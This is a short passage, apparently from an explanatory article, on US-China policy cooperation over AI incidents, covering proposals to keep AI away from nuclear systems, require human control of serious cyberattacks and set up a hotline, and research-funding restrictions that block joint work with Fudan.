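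Researchers could help by writing a shared definition and testing it on incidents that are already public. This is work on protocols and wouldn't require access to a secret model. American and Chinese security experts already have an unofficial dialogue, whose proposals include keeping AI away from nuclear systems, requiring human control of serious cyberattacks and setting up a hotline (The Jerusalem Post's *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis*).

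But the new dialogue is between governments and hasn't removed the restrictions on universities. An American professor who wanted to write the definition with colleagues at Fudan could not use a Pentagon research grant for the joint work, because Fudan has been on the Pentagon's list since July.
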